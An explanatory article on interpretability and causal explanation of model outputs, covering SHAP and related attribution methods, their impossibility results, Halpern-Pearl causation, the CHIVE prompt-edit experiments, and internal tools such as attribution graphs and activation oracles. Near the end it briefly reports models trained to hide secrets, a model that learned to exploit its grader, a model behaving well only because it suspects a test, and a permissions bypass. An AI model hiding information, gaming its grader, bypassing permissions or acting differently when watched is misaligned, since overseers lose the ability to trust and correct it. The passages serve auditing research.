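LIME, the method introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, scores the features of one input. It makes many altered copies of the input, for example by deleting random words from a review, and runs the original model on each copy. It then fits a linear model to the results, counting copies close to the original more heavily and keeping only a few non-zero weights, which are the scores. Because the alterations are random, two runs can give different scores, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook this kind of uncertainty.

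SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. Start with a baseline input, such as a random training example, and replace its features one at a time with those of the input to be explained. Record how much the output changes when feature *j* goes in. The change depends on which features went in earlier, so SHAP averages it over every possible order and over many baselines:

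$$\Phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,p\}\setminus\{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *p* is the number of features, and *S* is a set of features added before *j*. *v*(*S*) is the average output when the features in *S* have the input's values and all the others have baseline values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *j*.

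A two-word example shows the averaging. Suppose we add a negation term to the film-review model, so that it scores "great" alone at +1.6, "not" alone at −0.5, "not great" at −1.0, and a review with neither word at 0.

| Order | Change from adding "great" | Change from adding "not" |
|---|---|---|
| "great" first | +1.6 | −2.6 |
| "not" first | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Average (SHAP score) | +0.55 | −1.55 |

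"Great" gets a positive score, yet deleting it from "not great" would raise the output from −1.0 to −0.5. If the output for "not great" were −2.1 instead, "great" would get a score of zero, although deleting it would raise the output by 1.6. A feature with a score of zero can therefore still affect the output, contrary to what the clinical-trial study assumed. Ten features have 1,024 subsets, and the number doubles with each added feature, so SHAP programs usually estimate the average from a sample of subsets.

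Integrated Gradients, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), uses slopes. The user picks one baseline *x*′, such as a black image, and the program moves from it to the input *x* in a straight line. At each step, it computes how steeply the output is rising or falling with each feature. A feature's score is its average slope along the path times the distance the feature moved:

$$\Phi_j = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha$$

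According to *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019), a sum over 20 to 300 steps comes within 5% of the true integral, but how to choose the baseline is still an open question.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients share two properties that LIME lacks. (Integrated Gradients needs a reasonably smooth model for the first.) Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline *X*:

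$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - E[f(X)]$$

Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate curves, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its curve were the whole model. Many researchers trusted SHAP and Integrated Gradients more than simpler methods because of these properties.

### A positive score where the output is falling

Take a model with one feature *t* whose output rises with slope 3 up to *t* = 0.9 and then falls with slope −5:

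$$f(t) = \begin{cases} 3t & t \le 0.9 \\ 2.7 - 5(t-0.9) & t > 0.9 \end{cases}$$

The input is 1 and the baseline is 0. Since f(1) = 2.2 and f(0) = 0, completeness requires the feature's score to be +2.2, which Integrated Gradients computes as 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × (−5). But raising the feature from 1 to 1.1 lowers the output to 1.7, so a person who took the positive score as a reason to raise the feature would get a worse result.

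A second model, g(t) = 2.2t, also outputs 2.2 at t = 1 and has a score of +2.2. When t increases to 1.1, its output rises to 2.42. Anyone who sees only the output and the score can't tell the two models apart, although they respond to the change in opposite ways.

The score does correctly predict one change, a fall of 2.2 in the output if the feature returned to its baseline value. But the baseline is far from the current value, and with several features, completeness only guarantees that their scores add up to the change in output when all the features move to the baseline at once. LIME does better here. A line fitted to points spread evenly on both sides of 1 has slope −5 if all the points are above 0.9, and the slope drifts towards −1 as the points spread out. The direction is right, but the size depends on the spread, a setting that the user may not know about.

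### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that pairs like *f* and *g* exist for almost any question about a model's behaviour near an input. They treat each question as a hypothesis test. For example, a user may want to know whether the output rises or falls as feature *j* moves within a distance δ of its present value, with "rises" as the null hypothesis and "falls" as the alternative. The user applies a rule, possibly a randomised one, to the scores to decide whether to reject "rises". The rule's specificity is its lowest probability of keeping "rises" across all models whose output rises, and its sensitivity is its lowest probability of rejecting "rises" across all models whose output falls.

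A perfect rule gets 1 on both. A coin toss gets 0.5 on both, and always rejecting gets 0 and 1. Any rule that ignores the scores has a specificity and a sensitivity that add up to 1, and Bilodeau and colleagues call this random guessing. Their main theorem says that for every complete and linear method, and every rule based on its scores,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

so no such rule can be guaranteed to beat guessing.

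The theorem requires the baseline to include some values of the feature outside the neighbourhood, and a single training example is enough. It also requires a class of models rich enough to include ones that have either behaviour inside the neighbourhood and follow straight lines of any required slope outside it. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition. Linear models don't, because they have the same slope everywhere.

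The proof changes the model outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about until the score takes any chosen value. A model that rises in the neighbourhood and one that falls there can therefore have the same score. If the user's rule rejects "rises" with probability *r* given that score, it is right about the rising model with probability 1 − *r* and about the falling one with probability *r*. These probabilities add up to 1, so the rule's worst-case probabilities of being right about rising and falling models add up to at most 1.

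The result concerns what scores can guarantee to a user who knows only the scores and the type of model, such as a neural network. It does not establish how often scores mislead people about the networks that training produces. Bilodeau and colleagues also calculate how often the score and the slope have different signs across the simple models axⁿ − x, with *a* drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, an input of 1 and a baseline that averages zero. The slope is positive when *a* exceeds 1/n, but the score is positive only when *a* exceeds some number above 2. The signs disagree more than a quarter but less than half of the time, so in this family the score's sign predicts the slope's sign better than a coin toss would, but not well enough to rely on.

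### Tests on eight datasets

To test real networks, Bilodeau and colleagues used five tabular datasets (wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, the location of proteins in *E. coli*, and the age of abalone) and three image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). They trained ten networks on each dataset from different random starts. Average test accuracy was between 80% and 100% on every dataset except abalone, where the target is a number and the mean squared error was 4.5.

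For each network, they took 20 test inputs and computed scores with SHAP, Integrated Gradients, LIME, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over slightly noisy copies of the input. They found the true answers by running the network on 20 copies of each input with one feature shifted by up to 10% of its range in either direction. One task was to predict whether raising or lowering the feature gave the higher output. The other was to predict whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature, meaning that it varied more than in 80% of comparison cases. For images, each feature was a single pixel, and they tested ten pixels per image.

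They tried 40 cut-off values for the scores and plotted the rate of correct detections against the rate of false alarms. For SHAP and Integrated Gradients, the curves were close to the line for random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing on some tabular datasets but no better on others, and users had no way to know beforehand which case applied. Every method was close to guessing on images.

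The image results deserve less weight, because few people want to know what happens when one pixel gets 10% brighter. The results for tabular data are harder to dismiss, because a credit applicant may well ask what a modest change in one feature would do. The networks were also small and trained in the ordinary way, rather than built to defeat the attribution methods.

### When the scores can be trusted

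The gradient is reliable for small enough changes. In the example, its value at *t* = 1 is −5, which gives the right direction, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a rule based on the gradient can reach a specificity and sensitivity of 1 as the neighbourhood shrinks towards the input. How small the change must be depends on the model and can't be determined from the gradient alone, so the user has no bound on the error without also knowing a limit on how fast the slope changes. If the slope changes by at most β per unit, the gradient's prediction for a move of size *h* is off by at most βh²/2. With β = 20 and *h* = 0.1, a slope of −5 means a fall between 0.4 and 0.6.

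Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, extend this point to several kinds of explanation for tabular data. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other inputs that the model's output alone does not. Gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions in general, but informative if there is a limit on how fast the slope can change. SHAP scores are informative for decision trees only if the depth of the trees is limited. Collecting more explanations doesn't help, because a flexible enough model can match any finite number of them and still predict anything on other inputs. This standard is strict because an explanation must let a user exclude something with certainty. Günther and colleagues leave open whether many explanations could make some behaviours improbable.

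SHAP scores can be used to predict how a linear model will respond, provided that the user knows the baseline. In a linear model, a feature's score is its weight times the difference between its value and the average. Suppose income has a weight of +0.5 and an applicant earns two units less than average. Her score for income is −1.0, although earning more would help her. A user who knows the average can divide −1.0 by −2 to recover the weight, but someone who sees only the minus sign may conclude that a higher income would count against her.

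In *InstaSHAP*, Enouen and Liu (2025) reply to the impossibility theorems that SHAP measures a function's height, not its slope, so a test shouldn't read a score as a slope. For the function cos(2πx₁) + sin(2πx₂), the first feature scores zero at x₁ = 1/4, where the cosine is steepest. They recommend looking at the SHAP score across all values of the feature, which gives a curve whose slope is visible. In the one-feature example, this curve is *f* itself. This is a fair account of what SHAP measures, but most explanations report only a single score, which doesn't show the slope. The curve is also an inefficient way to answer a what-if question, because each point takes many runs of the model on altered inputs, while one run would give the output directly.

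Enouen and Liu consider interactions between features the real weakness of SHAP, and they suggest checking for them by training an additive model on the same data. If the additive model matches the black box's accuracy or reproduces its predictions, SHAP scores are generally trustworthy for that dataset. Many tabular datasets will pass this check, but Enouen and Liu found a large gap between the two models on a bird-recognition task. Matching accuracy alone is weaker evidence than reproducing predictions, since two equally accurate models can still respond differently to a change in the input.

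Interactions between features can mislead even a careful reader who looks at a whole plot of scores. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) plotted a heart disease model's SHAP scores for age, using one patient and the 50 most similar patients. The scores rise with age, so a doctor would expect the patient's predicted risk to be higher if he were older. When they increased only the patient's age, the predicted risk fell. Changing age also alters the scores of other features, such as chest pain during exercise, and the age plot doesn't show those changes.

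In an additive model each score depends only on its own feature, so this can't happen. Günther and colleagues prove an approximate version for a group of similar patients. If fixing any one of the *d* features leaves an average variance of at most ε in that feature's score, then an additive model fits the original within that group with a mean squared error of at most d²ε. The guarantee is loose. With ten features and ε = 0.001, it allows a mean squared error of 0.1, or a typical error of about 0.3 in a predicted probability.

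A model can depend on a feature even if the feature's SHAP score is zero at every point in the data. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, constructed a function for which this happens. SHAP mixes values from different inputs, so it runs the model on combinations that never occur, and the outputs for those combinations can cancel the feature's effect. If the analyst first shuffles each column of the data table separately, a small average score does show that dropping the feature would have little impact. This helps the analyst decide which features to keep, but doesn't answer questions about a single input.

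When features are strongly correlated, retraining the same kind of model with a different random seed can also reverse which of them SHAP ranks higher. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) found unstable SHAP rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. A lender that updates its model could therefore give the next applicant a different main reason for the same refusal.

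Attribution scores can still help people find faults in a model. In experiments in *Why Should I Trust You?*, non-experts used LIME explanations to pick which of two classifiers would work better in the real world, and to greatly improve a poor text classifier by changing its features. To find faults this way, people need scores that point to something suspicious, which they can then check.

### Running the model again

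The direct way to check is the one Weld and Bansal proposed, which is to change the input and run the model again. A question about a whole range of changes takes more than one run. Suppose a user wants to know whether any change of up to δ moves the output by at least ε, and knows that the output changes by at most *L* per unit of input. If such a change exists, other changes within ε/L of it also move the output, so random trials have a fair chance of hitting one. With *n* trials over *p* features, Bilodeau and colleagues show that the chance of detecting it is at least

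$$1 - \left(1 - \left(\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^p\right)^n$$

and there are no false alarms, because the user reports only changes that actually happened. The table shows how many runs give a 90% chance of detection, for a 1% movement in the output, changes of up to 5% in the features, and *L* = 1.

| Features that may change together | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 14 |
| 5 | 224 |
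| 10 | about 22,000 |
| 20 | about 209 million |

Testing one feature at a time, which is what most people ask about, takes far less computation than a typical SHAP calculation. The computation grows exponentially with the number of features tested in combination, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no method that only runs the model can do much better in the worst case. A twenty-word prompt, for example, has about a million versions that differ only in which words are missing. The calculation also requires knowing *L*, the limit on how fast the output can change. Without such a limit, a model may behave differently between any two tested points, and no finite number of runs can rule this out.

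People who want to know how a model will respond often can't run it themselves. A bank, for example, won't let a refused applicant test its model on a thousand altered versions of her application. Günther and colleagues therefore want the provider to run the model and report the results on an "explanation card". For the heart-disease model, the provider varies age for every patient in the group, reruns the model, and draws the largest and smallest changes as two lines around the SHAP plot. The doctor can read the plot as a prediction if the lines are close together, but not if they are far apart. Günther and colleagues suggest these cards could help providers comply with the European Union's AI Act, which from December 2027 requires providers of many high-risk systems to give professional users the information they need to interpret outputs.

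Their card for a refused loan applicant, based on a decision tree trained on German credit data, advises saving 100 marks. It adds that saving more would also work as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account, that housing makes no difference, and that changing jobs might alter the decision.

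## How can the cause of an output be established?

Rerunning a model on an edited input shows how the edit affects the output, but not always what caused the original output, because a feature can cause an output that the model would have given without it. The usual test for a cause is the but-for test, which courts apply to injuries. Under this test, A caused B if B would not have happened without A. The test fails when two causes are each enough to produce B, because B would still have happened if one of them were absent.

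### Two cues that each suffice

Suppose a language model answers C to a multiple-choice question. Someone then adds two cues, which are pieces of text that point to an answer without giving evidence for it. One cue is the remark "I believe the answer is B" and the other is a check mark beside option B. Either cue alone is enough to change the model's answer.

| User's remark | Check mark | Answer |
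|---|---|---|
| present | present | B |
| absent | present | B |
| present | absent | B |
| absent | absent | C |

Suppose a model's input contains two cues, each enough to make it answer B instead of C. Deleting either cue alone leaves the answer unchanged, so by the but-for test neither caused it, even though deleting both changes the answer to C. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) discusses the same puzzle with a forest fire, where lightning and an arsonist would each have been enough to start it.

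The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl repaired the test by asking whether the outcome depends on the candidate cause under some contingency. If the check mark had been missing, deleting the user's remark would have turned B into C, so the remark counts as a cause, and by the same reasoning so does the check mark. The definition has to limit which contingencies are allowed, or too many things would count as causes. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, uses a simple limit, which is that other facts may only be held as they actually were. The facts *X* = *x* are then a cause of an outcome φ if both occurred, if there are other variables *W* with actual values *w* and an alternative value *x*′ such that

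$$[X \leftarrow x',\; W \leftarrow w]\;\neg\varphi$$

and if no smaller part of *X* would do. The formula means that φ fails to happen when someone sets *X* to *x*′ and keeps *W* at *w*. If *W* is empty, this is the but-for test, as *Mathematical Explanations* (2024) points out. With the two cues, it doesn't help to hold the check mark in place, because the check mark produces B by itself. Changing both cues at once does give C, so under the 2015 definition the cause is the pair, and each cue is part of a cause.

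Anyone who deletes cues from this prompt one at a time will wrongly conclude that the model ignores them. Testing every combination of cues avoids this mistake, but, as with SHAP, the number of combinations soon becomes too large to test.

A second kind of case produces the same pattern of outputs as the table above. A lender's program refuses any application with a fraud flag and runs its credit model only on the rest. One applicant has a fraud flag and debts so large that the credit model would have refused him. He is still refused if we remove only the flag or only the debts, but approved if we remove both. Only the flag affected the actual decision, because the credit model never ran. Philosophers call this preemption, and they call the two-cue case overdetermination. Halpern's definition separates them by using a fact from inside the program, that the credit model issued no refusal.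 If we hold that fact fixed and remove the flag, the applicant is approved, so the flag is a cause by itself and the debts are not.

Whether something counts as a cause therefore depends on which variables the analyst includes. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) states that A may be a cause of B in one causal model and not in another. An analyst who leaves out whether the credit model ran will count the flag and the debts as joint causes. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) also disputes how the Halpern–Pearl theory distinguishes preemption from overdetermination, so the definition isn't settled. For AI systems, this means that even trying every possible edit to the input can't always identify the cause.

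### When the same prompt gives different answers

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token and usually picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore produce different responses, so a change in the response after an edit to the prompt may be due to chance. Suppose a cue has no effect, and a model answers B 70% of the time with or without it. If a researcher takes one response with the cue and one without, exactly one of them will be B in 42% of trials (2 × 0.7 × 0.3).

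The remedy is to collect many responses to each version and compare how often the behaviour occurs. With *n* responses per version and true rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

For a behaviour that occurs about half the time, the margin of error is roughly 44 percentage points either way with 10 responses per version and 25 points with 30. An edit with no effect would appear to shift the rate by 50 points or more in about one in 24 experiments with 10 responses per version, and in about one in 7,400 with 30. Detecting small effects takes far more responses, because halving the margin requires four times as many.

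A cue's effect on the rate of an answer is slightly different from its effect on a single response, which is what people ask about. Removing a cue may lower the rate of answer B from 90% to 40%, but nobody can say whether the model would still have given one particular B without the cue. Beckers extended the Halpern–Pearl definition to nondeterministic models in 2025, according to *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026). The largest experiments on language models measure rates.

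### CHIVE

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of experiment. Their program, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), identifies odd behaviour in a model's responses to ordinary prompts, then edits the prompts to find out what causes it. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots.

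CHIVE first runs the model under study 30 times on each prompt. An investigator model, usually Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and rates how unexpected they are from 1 to 5. A prompt goes forward if it scores at least 3 and the unexpected behaviour occurs in at least 30% of responses. The investigator also writes a yes-or-no question for detecting the behaviour in a single response, and this question stays fixed so that later rates are comparable. The investigator runs 5 to 15 experiments, each time editing the prompt and collecting 30 new responses, and a separate model answers the fixed question for every response. Finally, a judge model scores from 1 to 10 how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation, and only investigations scoring at least 8 supply evaluation data.

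One investigation looked at why Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, misdescribed a function in a script that a user had asked it to explain. The function, randomNum(max, min), picks a random whole number from 0 up to but not including max, then adds min. So randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma's explanation gave the range as 2 to 9. The range was wrong in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the parameters a and b without changing the arithmetic, the error appeared in 1 of 30. Further edits narrowed down the cause.

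| Edit to the prompt | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Rename max and min to a and b | 3% |
| Rename only max, to a | 17% |
| Rename only min, to offset | 7% |
| Rename both, to multiplier and offset | 10% |
| Rename both, to range and offset | 20% |
| Rename both, to upper and lower | 57% |
| Add a comment explaining what each parameter does | 73% |
| Ask the model to find bugs | 43% |
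| Show the function without the rest of the script | 93% |

Renaming either parameter removes most of the error, so each name passes the but-for test. Unlike in the two-cue case, the error depends on both names. The table also shows that a causal claim has to specify an alternative. The names max and min make a difference of 83 points compared with a and b, but only 30 compared with upper and lower.

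Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the investigator's written explanations to be partly wrong. In this example, the investigator lists "avoiding calling out a bug to stay helpful" as a refuted hypothesis, though asking for bugs halved the error rate. Karvonen and colleagues therefore take their evaluation data only from the measured rates. They turn each investigation into up to four claims that a particular edit changes the behaviour's rate by at least 30 percentage points. A claim is labelled true if the edit moved the rate by at least 50 points and false if it moved it by at most 15. Results between 15 and 50 points produce no claim, which excludes the bug-finding edit. Because of this wide gap, sampling noise will rarely cause a claim to be mislabelled. The false claims are still plausible because the investigator thought each of those edits was worth trying.

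An investigation for the evaluation data costs about $1.90 in investigator fees, including $0.96 for the experiments and $0.75 for the judge. A full run over 4,714 prompts costs about $3,300. A cheaper version for training data, with 10 responses per prompt and fewer edits, costs about $0.90 per investigation, or $26,000 for 28,330 investigations. These figures exclude the cost of running the model under study. Alibaba's open model Qwen3.5-397B can do the investigator's work for less than a tenth of the price without lowering the quality of the labels, because they come from resampling rather than from the investigator's judgement.

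Some causes are hard to guess. One user asked Qwen3-8B, a much smaller Alibaba model, to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and the reason given in its visible reasoning was that the show was a big hit. When the investigator moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model chose it in only 4 of 30. In another case, a user's remark about being "hooked on being accepted" turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline. When the investigator changed "I'm hooked on" to "I love", the story remained a comedy.

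The evaluation data are skewed towards behaviours with clear causes. Karvonen and colleagues removed claims with a vague mechanism, such as a fictional character's name switching from Sarah to Anna after trivial rewording. They also removed claims that a second set of edits failed to reproduce and claims whose edit changed several things at once. This left 1,294 of 4,433 claims for Gemma-3-27B. More capable models had fewer behaviours with a concrete cause, so clear examples may become rarer as models improve.

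### Intervening inside the network

Editing a prompt can show that the names max and min cause an error, but not what happens inside the network between reading the names and making the error. Researchers study this by changing the activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes. In the basic method, activation patching, a researcher runs the model on one prompt and stores its activations. She then runs it on a second prompt, replaces the activations at a chosen layer and token with the stored ones, and lets the rest of the computation continue. If the output changes to what the first prompt would have produced, the replaced activations carried the information that made the two outputs differ.

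For Gemma's error, a researcher could copy the activations at the parameter names from the a/b version into the max/min version and see whether the error disappears. Patching can also hold an internal fact at its actual value while the input changes, a step in Halpern's definition that prompt edits can't carry out. To do this, the researcher runs the edited prompt and replaces one component's activations with those from the original run.

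*Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning* (2024) applies the method to the hypothesis that, when a model learns a task from examples in the prompt, earlier layers work out the answer and later layers put it into the label words that the examples use. If so, inserting the last token's activations from one run into another run with different label words should produce the first run's answer in the second run's label words. This is a demanding prediction because neither prompt would produce that output by itself.

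Patching needs a pair of prompts that differ in the right way and a guess about where to patch. Activations are also unlabelled numbers, and a single one typically takes part in several unrelated jobs. A sparse autoencoder separates them into more meaningful parts. It is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions *d*ᵢ and approximates each list of activations *h* as a sum of a few of them:

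$$h \approx b + \sum_i a_i d_i \quad \text{with most } a_i = 0$$

where *b* is a fixed starting point. Each direction is called a feature, which in this setting means a pattern inside the network and not a piece of the input. People or language models name a feature by looking at the texts in which it is most active. One might respond to Texas, another to legal language.

### Tracing the capital of Texas

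An attribution graph shows which features influenced which others in producing one particular output. Anthropic introduced the method in *Circuit Tracing*. Researchers first build a replacement model, in which features take over part of the original network's calculations, and then compute how much each feature raises or lowers the activity of the others. They add error terms for whatever the features fail to reproduce and remove the weak connections. Because the graph describes the replacement model, it is a hypothesis about the original.

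*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studies Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku using a replacement model with 30 million features. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku answered "Austin". It could have worked out the state first or memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The graph also contains a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

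Lindsey and colleagues then tested the graph on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and made the model name other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features left Texas active but made the model name something other than a capital. In the most direct test, they suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". The prompt still mentioned only Dallas, so the intermediate representation of the state must have causally affected the answer.

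This is strong evidence about one prompt. The graphs gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are successes. Their intervention method also guarantees some of the predicted effects on other features, so they rely mainly on changes in the model's final output as evidence. The original graphs do not explain the model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens, but a later article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online research series, describes a way to include them.

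### Descriptions in plain English

Attribution graphs take time to read, so other researchers train language models to describe activations in words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train a pair of models. The verbaliser turns an activation *h* into a short text *z*, and the reconstructor tries to recover *h* from that text alone. Training reduces the average error

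$$\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2$$

where AR is the reconstructor. The trained pairs recover 60% to 80% of the variation in activations. Nothing in this formula requires *z* to be readable or true. It stays readable largely because both models first practise on ordinary summaries.

The descriptions often contain invented details, such as quotations that aren't in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than specifics, especially when they recurred over several tokens. They also checked that the descriptions have some causal connection to the output. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet with "rabbit", and the description at the end of the preceding line mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and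 added the difference between the results to the model's activations. This changed the rhyme about half the time, sometimes with clumsy results.

The same tool helped establish which of two competing causes produced an answer. Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a calculator that researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had already worked out the answer while reading the question. An attribution graph supported this, showing that a feature for "ends in 91" from the earlier calculation outweighed one for "ends in 92" from the calculator. The two sources could be told apart because the calculator's result was false. If it had returned 491, the sources would have agreed, and deleting the calculator's result might not have changed the answer.

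An activation oracle is a language model that answers a researcher's specific questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on about a million examples, each with another model's activations in place of some of the oracle's input. The training tasks included answering questions about hidden instructions, answering yes-or-no questions about a text, and guessing the words before or after the activations. The best oracles could extract secrets from models trained to conceal them. In one test, 20 models had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word in 21% of attempts, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that reads a model's internals.

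*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may seem to read a model's thoughts when it is only reconstructing the surrounding text and answering from that. A reader of the transcript could do the same. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rephrasings of the question changed their own oracles' scores by up to 10%, and that the oracles could use what was in the question to make up a confident answer.

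### Do the tools help anyone predict an edit's effect?

CHIVE's claims can be used to test whether reading activations helps predict what a model will do. Karvonen and colleagues gave a predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, a transcript and a claim that a certain edit would change the behaviour, then asked for the probability that the claim was true. In some runs, the predictor could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder attached to the model under study. The models under study were Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-8B. The table gives results for Gemma, with two other companies' models also serving as predictors. The figures are AUC, here the chance that a true claim gets a higher probability than a false one.

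| Available to the predictor | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two of them made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The results for Qwen3-8B were similar, including when it reasoned before answering. Karvonen and colleagues tried to improve the results by varying the number of calls and tokens, rewriting the instructions, and having Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool. Restoring the claims that the quality filters had removed made no difference either.

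The predictors did use the tools. In one success, Gemma had wrongly explained a fragment of decompiled code as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation, and the predictor had to estimate the probability that Gemma would make the same mistake without the surrounding code. The autoencoder's descriptions repeated the optimisation idea and contained nothing specific to decompilers. This suggested a memorised association, so the predictor correctly raised its probability from 0.25 to 0.72. In one failure, Gemma had looked up a video streamer called "xqc", whom the user never mentioned, after copying the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor decided that the default was irrelevant and wrongly lowered its probability from 0.56 to 0.32.

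Karvonen and colleagues examined the autoencoder's descriptions for 479 claims in which the edit changed the behaviour. The descriptions almost always covered both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 3 claims, or 0.6%. Checking every token instead of just those the predictor chose raised this to 1.2%. Looser hints appeared for 47% of claims where the edit mattered and 30% where it didn't, but they added almost nothing to what the predictor could work out from the transcript. With the tool, the predictor also more often predicted that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% for edits that had no effect and fell from 73% to 63% for edits that did.

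Karvonen and colleagues suggest several reasons. Activations may not contain enough information about causes, in which case researchers would need to look at the network's weights or circuits. This seems plausible, since an activation records what the network computed on one prompt and a claim about an edit concerns a different prompt. Alternatively, the information may be there but current tools don't extract it, or the predictors may need better ways of using those tools.

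The same kinds of tools had helped with models that researchers deliberately altered. A model trained to hide the word "gold" may have a strong internal representation of gold in a conversation that never mentions it, so an auditor can look for represented concepts that are absent from the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited a model that had secretly learned to exploit flaws in the system that graded it during training. Their autoencoder helped automated auditors find the root cause without access to the training data, though sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. In the natural cases that CHIVE finds, the cause is usually visible in the prompt, so looking for absent concepts does not help an auditor work out which of the many visible details matters.

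Some researchers defend these tools as a source of hypotheses that other methods can test. Karvonen and colleagues examined this claim using four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested a cause. They described each behaviour to older Claude models that could not have read about the cases and asked for five guesses. In every case, the right cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. To be useful as a source of hypotheses, a tool would have to suggest causes that a capable model wouldn't think of without it, and these cases don't show that.

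The test has limits that favour reading the transcript. The predictors could look at activations but not change them, because steering or patching would nearly amount to running the experiment they had to predict. This excluded the methods that established the Texas result. Nobody knows the highest achievable score, because some effects may be unpredictable without running the edit. The data also includes only causes that a prompt edit can reveal. In the discussion of *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, Samuel Marks, one of the paper's authors, called it a fair test and evidence against the tools, but said he expected them to help most in other settings, such as when a model avoids serious harm only because it suspects a test. Checking this with edits would require a scenario that looks completely real and gives the model a chance to kill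 someone, which is very hard to build.

Nobody can check a tool's answer in those cases. Anthropic uses such tools in its system cards, the reports that accompany its new models, to support statements about a model's reasoning, for example that it viewed a permissions bypass as legitimate. Karvonen and colleagues point out that this statement reassures readers only if it implies a counterfactual claim, that the model would not have bypassed the permissions if it had not viewed the bypass as legitimate. They conclude that these tools provide only suggestive evidence for causal claims until someone confirms the claims by intervening.

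### Training a model to predict itself

CHIVE's experiments can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues showed a model its own transcript, asked whether a particular edit would change its behaviour, and trained it to give the right yes-or-no answer. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims from investigations by Claude Opus, and Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000 claims from its investigations of itself. Self-investigation matters because developers of the most capable model have no stronger one to investigate it.

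Both models improved substantially on investigations left out of training, including some whose prompts came from a different source. Their final AUC was within 0.03 of Claude Opus 4.8's on the same transcripts. On the unfiltered claims, they did slightly better than Opus, mainly where the mechanism was vague.

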